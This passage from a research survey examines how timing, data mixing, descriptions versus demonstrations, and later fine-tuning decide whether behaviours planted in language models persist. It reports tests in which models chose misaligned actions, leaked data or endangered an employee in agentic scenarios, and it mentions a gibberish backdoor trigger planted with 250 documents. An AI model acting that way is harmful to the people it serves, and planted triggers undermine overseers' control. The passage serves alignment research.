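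Reinforcement learning may also produce a broad disposition directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that training on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. OpenAI had looked for this kind of breadth in the documents and had not found it.

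By contrast, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that documents about a constitution improved behaviour on agentic tests and that these effects could last through reinforcement learning. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind Tice and colleagues' study, objects that this work did not include reinforcement learning that pushes a model towards bad behaviour, and that Anthropic gave too little detail for others to repeat it.

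Geodesic has also become more cautious about its own method, which it now calls "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when production post-training follows. But it is still testing early training, because its researchers think long reinforcement learning may itself be the main source of misaligned behaviour, which could be hard to remove afterwards. They are preparing large open models with documents and early fine-tuning, then putting them through reinforcement learning on agentic tasks to see whether the preparation prevents such behaviour.

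## What decides whether a planted behaviour lasts: timing, mixing, form and later training

OpenAI's results on agents differed from those of Li, Wichers and colleagues, but their studies differed in several ways at once. Whether a planted behaviour lasts may depend on when the model sees the data, what other data it is mixed with, whether it describes the behaviour or demonstrates it, and what the model trains on next. Few experiments change only one of these factors, but some come close.

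### Early or late insertion

Tice and colleagues compared three times for inserting their documents about AI. The first model was trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, the second only in midtraining (the last 9% of base training), and the third only in a short extra stage at the end, where they made up half of the stage's one billion tokens. The second and third models used the same 500 million tokens of documents, while the first used about 5.5 billion.

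The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. After post-training, the system prompt was "You are an AI assistant".

| Documents | Inserted | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Positive | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Positive | Final stage only | 0.9% | 14.4% |
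| Negative | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Negative | Final stage only | 73.5% | 47.5% |

In the base models, late documents had the larger effect in both directions, probably because the models had only just trained on them.

When positive documents were included throughout training, about four fifths of the gap to the model without documents survived post-training, compared with 54% when they were included only in midtraining and 61% when they were included only in the final stage. The model that saw them throughout also had eleven times as many document tokens, so early insertion may not explain why its effect lasted better. Persistence didn't simply increase with earlier insertion either, since the midtraining version kept less of its effect than the final-stage version even though both used the same documents.

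Negative documents had a more lasting effect when they were added late in training, and those models remained about six points worse than the model without documents. The ranking of the positive versions also varied with the setup. When the rest of the training data contained little text about AI and the test had no system prompt, the final-stage version chose the misaligned action 11.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the version with documents throughout. Each result comes from one training run.

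Late insertion lets a developer try several sets of documents on one pretrained model instead of repeating pretraining for each. It also reduced general ability slightly less, with the average on seven benchmarks falling to 47% rather than 45%.

### Content or order

One reader of an early version of the study objected that the content of the documents might explain the persistence better than their place in training. He proposed this test:

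1. Take an ordinary pretrained model.
2. Train it on the same number and kind of documents as the model that had them from the start.
3. Apply the same post-training.
4. Continue fine-tuning on other data and see whether the effect survives.

He gave this model a 50% chance of showing similar persistence. The version with documents in the final stage is close to what he proposed, and its result supports him, since it ended within two points of the version with documents throughout. But it had about a tenth as many documents, so nobody has yet run the full test. One of the researchers replied that inserting documents early might still be worthwhile, because developers need the last steps of training for other abilities.

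Minder and colleagues controlled content more tightly in their work on first-person reflections. In midtraining, they fed the annotated documents to the late version again but computed the loss only on the reflections. Both versions therefore learned from the same tokens in a different order. After identical post-training, the early version chose the risky option in moral dilemmas less often than the late one. The difference was about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 with 3 billion.

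Content can't explain that difference, but order may not be the only cause. The learning rate was also falling during midtraining, and the reflections were concentrated in a much smaller amount of training. The best time may also depend on the behaviour. Minder and colleagues suggest that late reflections were enough for resistance to jailbreaks because recent exposure strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

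In work on safer pretraining data, the best time also depended on how the model generated text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions, such as rephrasing harmful text, that started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. With ordinary generation, models were often most robust when they first trained only on safe text and the interventions began after 20% or 60%. This advantage was clearest after later fine-tuning on harmless data. When the researchers steered generation towards safe text, starting the interventions at the beginning worked better.

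A result on planted beliefs suggests that order sometimes matters little. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a method called grafting. It trains documents into a base model, then adds the resulting change in weights to an assistant that someone has already post-trained from the same base:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + (\theta_{\text{base with documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

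The grafted assistant kept the planted beliefs and its general abilities, which suggests that the documents and post-training change largely independent aspects of the model. If so, post-training should leave such beliefs mostly intact. However, the comparison with real midtraining used only 200,000 instruction examples and no reinforcement learning. The paper also warns that grafting may fail when later training has to act on the behaviour, as when a developer trains a model to stop reward hacking.

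Training a finished assistant directly on the documents works much less well. In the same paper, it made the assistant's preferences less consistent. Other researchers who plant facts this way report that one open model ended 2–10% of its answers in gibberish. The documents have no chat format, so training on them may weaken the model's ability to end a reply properly.

Researchers could separate the effects of order and content by training one-billion-parameter models on the same set of documents, spread evenly through pretraining in one version and concentrated at the beginning, middle or end in others. The learning rate would be constant, so that it didn't vary with the documents' position. Each version would need several seeds and the same post-training, followed by further fine-tuning on unrelated data. If all versions finished equally well aligned, content would be a better explanation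 than order.

### Spreading scarce data through pretraining

If a small dataset is used only in one late stage, the model must train on it many times in succession. Researchers have tested the alternative, mixing the data into pretraining, with collections of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each about 300 million tokens long. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% from one of these collections. They then fine-tuned each model on the same collection until the loss on unseen examples stopped improving, and compared it with a model that saw the collection only in fine-tuning.

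If a collection of $D$ tokens makes up a share $\delta$ of $T$ training tokens, the model goes through it

$$E = \frac{\delta T}{D}$$

times. At 5%, that is about 33 passes. The table compares the best result for each collection with fine-tuning alone.

| Collection | Reduction in loss | Pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | Share of the gap to a three-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
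| Music notation | 2.0% | 1/1.75 | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1/1.56 | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1/1.40 | 23% |

On proofs, the smaller model did better than a model three times its size that was trained on the proofs only during fine-tuning. The models with early exposure also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, probably because they had less left to learn. As with brackets, a small reduction in loss corresponds to a large saving in tokens.

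The likely reason for the gain is that ordinary text limits memorisation. In fine-tuning on a specialised collection alone, loss on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes. When general text surrounded the same examples in pretraining, the model could repeat them dozens of times first. The researchers describe the loss on unseen examples as the sum of a falling training loss and a growing gap between training and test:

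$$L_{\text{test}}(T) = A\,T^{-a} + C + B\,T^{b}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive. More training helps until the last term grows faster than the first falls. A larger share of specialised data makes that point come earlier, so the best share depends on the length of pretraining. With music notation, a 10% share was best below 30 billion tokens, but 2% overtook 5% between 240 and 280 billion.

Spreading the data does not always beat fine-tuning alone. In long runs, collections of 3 or 30 million tokens gave smaller gains and sometimes did harm. Even at a 0.1% share, a run of 200 billion tokens goes through a 3-million-token collection about 67 times. Adding the 30-million-token collection only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better than using it from the start. The gains were larger when the general data contained little similar text. In an English-to-Japanese translation test, the gain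 from early translation examples rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%.

Mixing 10% or 20% ordinary text into fine-tuning slowed overfitting but did not close the gap with the models that had early exposure.

Because these experiments measure knowledge, and fine-tuning repeated the same material in both cases, they don't show that a behaviour spread through pretraining would survive training on something else. They do suggest that repeating a small set of documents for too long can harm a model. To test the link, researchers could plant a disposition using documents with 3, 30 and 300 million distinct tokens, either spread out or concentrated at the end, while keeping the total number of document tokens seen in training the same.

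### Ordinary answers mixed in or added afterwards

Mixing can also protect a behaviour during post-training. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers written by Claude Opus that follow a philosophy of impermanence. They tested the model on the email-agent scenario from Li, Wichers and colleagues and measured the average rate of leaking data and endangering an employee.

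This training almost eliminated the harmful actions, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 70% to 48%. To prevent the damage, de la Fuente and Conmy used replay, also training the model on 2,956 answers that the original Qwen model had written to unrelated requests. In one version they shuffled these answers in with the philosophy data from the start, and in another they used them only afterwards.

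| Fine-tuning data | GPQA | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Philosophy answers | 48% | about 2% |
| Philosophy answers mixed with Qwen's own answers | 69% | 4% |
| Philosophy answers, then Qwen's own answers | 71% | 41% |
| Philosophy answers mixed with Claude Sonnet's answers | 39% | 1% |

Both ways of using Qwen's own answers restored its science score, but only mixing kept the planted disposition. A likely explanation is that the mixed run had to reduce the loss on both kinds of answer at once:

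$$L = L_{\text{philosophy}} + L_{\text{ordinary}} .$$

When the model was trained on the ordinary answers afterwards, nothing in that later training reinforced the philosophy. The answers were also samples of the model's behaviour before the change, so training on them could return it towards that behaviour in general.

The mixed result holds across three seeds. The run with ordinary answers afterwards is weaker evidence because it came from an earlier series of experiments rather than a continuation of the same model. The paper also gives two figures for how often the model from that run endangered the employee, 35% and 48%, but both are far above the mixed model's rate of about 5%.

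It also mattered which model wrote the ordinary answers. Training on Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not restore the science score, though it left the disposition intact. Part of the original damage was a failure to give any final answer, and training on another model's style of reasoning may not fix that.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about mixing when they planted positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash. When they fine-tuned the model on trait conversations alone, after ordinary chat training, its behaviour was much more likely to collapse in strange ways. The model also sometimes became worse at using tools, because the conversations contained no tool calls. Mixing the conversations into the ordinary chat data helped a lot.

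A full test of timing would start every run from the same checkpoint, use the same philosophy data and ordinary answers, and vary only how many ordinary answers come after the last philosophy answer. If the disposition faded steadily as that number grew, developers could estimate how long a planted disposition lasts without practice.

### How much harmless training removes

A developer rarely stops training a model once it has the right disposition, so the behaviour also has to survive updates meant for other purposes. de la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released. One had only the philosophy fine-tuning, while the other had first trained on documents about the specification. Both then trained on answers to generic requests, which the researchers call a wash. They measured how much of the disposition each had lost as

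$$\text{loss of effect} = \frac{\text{harm after the wash} - \text{harm before it}}{\text{harm in the original model} - \text{harm before the wash}} .$$

The model without documents lost 88% of the effect at its worst point, and the model with documents lost 39%. The documents seem to protect a disposition that later demonstrations also support. But each curve comes from one run, and the model with documents had more training on the subject. A fair control would replace the documents with the same number of tokens of additional philosophy answers.

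Other comparisons varied how the researchers installed the disposition and how they tried to remove it:

- Changing all the weights during installation gave about the same durability as training a small adapter, a set of added weights.
- Continuing to train the same adapter removed more of the disposition than starting a new adapter or training all the weights at a low rate.
- The choice of ordinary requests mixed in during installation affected how much survived.

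Most of these comparisons are also single runs, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding what to use. They do show that whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning depends on which weights the fine-tuning changes.

Tice and colleagues also found that the benefit of positive documents persisted through harmless fine-tuning. In the first public version of their experiment, they took models that had completed post-training and trained them further on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. Afterwards, the models with ordinary data or negative documents made misaligned choices about as often as they had before post-training. The model with positive documents became slightly better aligned, perhaps because it also moved back towards its state before post-training, when it was already well aligned.

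This is a reason to plant a disposition before post-training even if post-training alone could produce the same scores, but it applies only when the later training is harmless. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of planted text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that small changes in the fine-tuning examples usually had a larger effect than large changes in the amount of text. When 2% of the examples contradicted the charter by favouring the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive. Without those examples, price made little difference.

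### Descriptions and demonstrations

Synthetic data can describe an AI's traits, such as honesty, in documents or demonstrate them in conversations. Google DeepMind researchers tried both. They wrote a short list of desired traits and generated articles, emails and forum threads about a Gemini model that has them. They also generated conversations in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning the list. They tested the trained models on tasks unlike the training conversations, such as resisting a user's delusions over many turns or using tools under pressure to break rules.

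The conversations improved results on all the safety tests. The documents improved most of them and often added to the benefit of the conversations. When models were asked to name important principles, the documents helped much more than the conversations alone. Early versions of the models could name the planted traits before they reliably acted on them, so quizzing a model about the planted values is a poor way to test whether its behaviour will keep reflecting them.

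For weeks the team could not get documents to work, often because the models lost general abilities. It suspects that starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant helped, along with careful scenarios and repeated rewriting, but it did not test these changes one at a time.

Baines and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using a charter with seven rules. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the rules, while the other two appeared only in earlier documents about the charter. Those documents raised compliance with the two rules from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

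Many of the documents contained examples of dispatchers applying the rules. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing rules with an equal amount of description, the improvement shrank in both models. They give the reduction as a factor of 0.73 in the larger model and 0.35 in the smaller, which could be the share of the improvement that remained or the share that disappeared. Either way, part of what looked like learning from descriptions came from demonstrations inside the documents.

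Stating a rule together with examples can still help a model apply it more widely. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, and it boxed only 10% of its answers on other subjects. When each training answer also included a sentence saying "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. But adding a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes instead raised the rate from 10% to 62.5%, so the stated rule seems to account for only part of the increase. The researchers can't explain the neutral sentence's effect.

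Researchers could best determine the effect of form by training models on the same rules written as descriptions, demonstrations or a mixture, with equal numbers of tokens and equally varied situations, and then testing rules that no later training demonstrates. If descriptions worked as well as demonstrations for those rules, developers could hope to use them to cover situations they can't safely stage.

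### Variety and surrounding text

A large collection of documents can be less varied than it looks. One team that plants facts with model-written documents found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its data. A lack of variety caused a more serious problem at Google DeepMind, where researchers tried to teach a model appropriate caution by writing conversations in which it asks for clarification of vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable, but after training on all of them the model asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?"

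If a trait fits the situation in nearly every training example, a model can reduce its loss by showing the trait everywhere. To find such patterns, the Google DeepMind team had a language model read batches of conversations, list recurring features and count them across the dataset. Removing conversations that opened with emotional reassurance reduced such openings in the model's replies from 26% to 20%. The researchers had suspected that these openings were connected to how often the model confirmed a user's delusions, but the removal did not change that rate. A model can therefore pick up superficial habits that don't affect its safety scores.

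Repeating a smaller set of documents sometimes works better than adding more variety. With a fixed budget of 20.5 million tokens, the team that had the "Sarah Chen" problem compared one pass over many documents with several passes over fewer. Three passes often gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour. This is consistent with the biography experiments, in which rewording was essential, because even the smaller set described each planted fact in many ways.

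Mixing ordinary web text with the documents helps stop the model from bringing up a planted fact in unrelated conversations, but it also makes the fact less prominent. A common recipe uses equal amounts of each. One team that used this recipe sometimes left out the web text because its models knew the fact but didn't use it in tasks. Earlier work had found, however, that leaving out the web text could make the fact easier to recognise as false. Baines and colleagues used equal amounts and OpenAI used no other text, yet the effects in both studies weakened or disappeared in harder tests, so the mix is unlikely to decide the outcome alone.

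### Design choices compared

This table sets these choices beside the ones that mattered for abstract data.

| Choice | What researchers tried | What changed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract data** | | | |
| Amount | A few million or about a billion tokens of Set | Small amounts helped, and the large amount did harm | Weak: model size and training method also differed |
| Timing | Stack before, during or after text | Most benefit before text, none after | Moderate for small models and multi-step questions |
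| Mixing | Brackets, automata or code in every batch (Stern and colleagues) | Models kept the generated skill, with no clear gain on text | Weak: untuned runs |
| Starting weights | Smaller token embeddings (Stern and colleagues) | The gain from automata disappeared | Good for the model tested, unknown for larger ones |
| Parts carried over | Attention layers, MLP layers or the whole model | Attention layers often helped most with recall | Good in tiny models, mixed for text |
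| **Planted behaviours** | | | |
| Number of examples | 100 to 500 documents for a gibberish trigger | 250 worked at every model size | Good for learning the trigger, not for survival |
| Timing of documents | Throughout, midtraining or a final stage (Tice and colleagues) | Positive documents worked at all three times | Moderate: unequal amounts and single runs |
| Timing of reflections | The same reflections early or late (Minder and colleagues) | Early was better in dilemmas, late was enough for jailbreaks | Moderate: matched content, but few runs |
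| Mixing in post-training | The model's own answers during or after the planted data (de la Fuente and Conmy) | Mixing kept the disposition, adding them later removed most of it | Good for mixing, weaker for the comparison |
| Form | Descriptions with or without demonstrations (Baines and colleagues) | Removing demonstrations weakened transfer to new rules | Moderate: two models in an invented setting |
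| Later training | 2% contrary examples (Baines and colleagues) | Behaviour changed sharply, stated values hardly changed | Good within that setting, untested in production |
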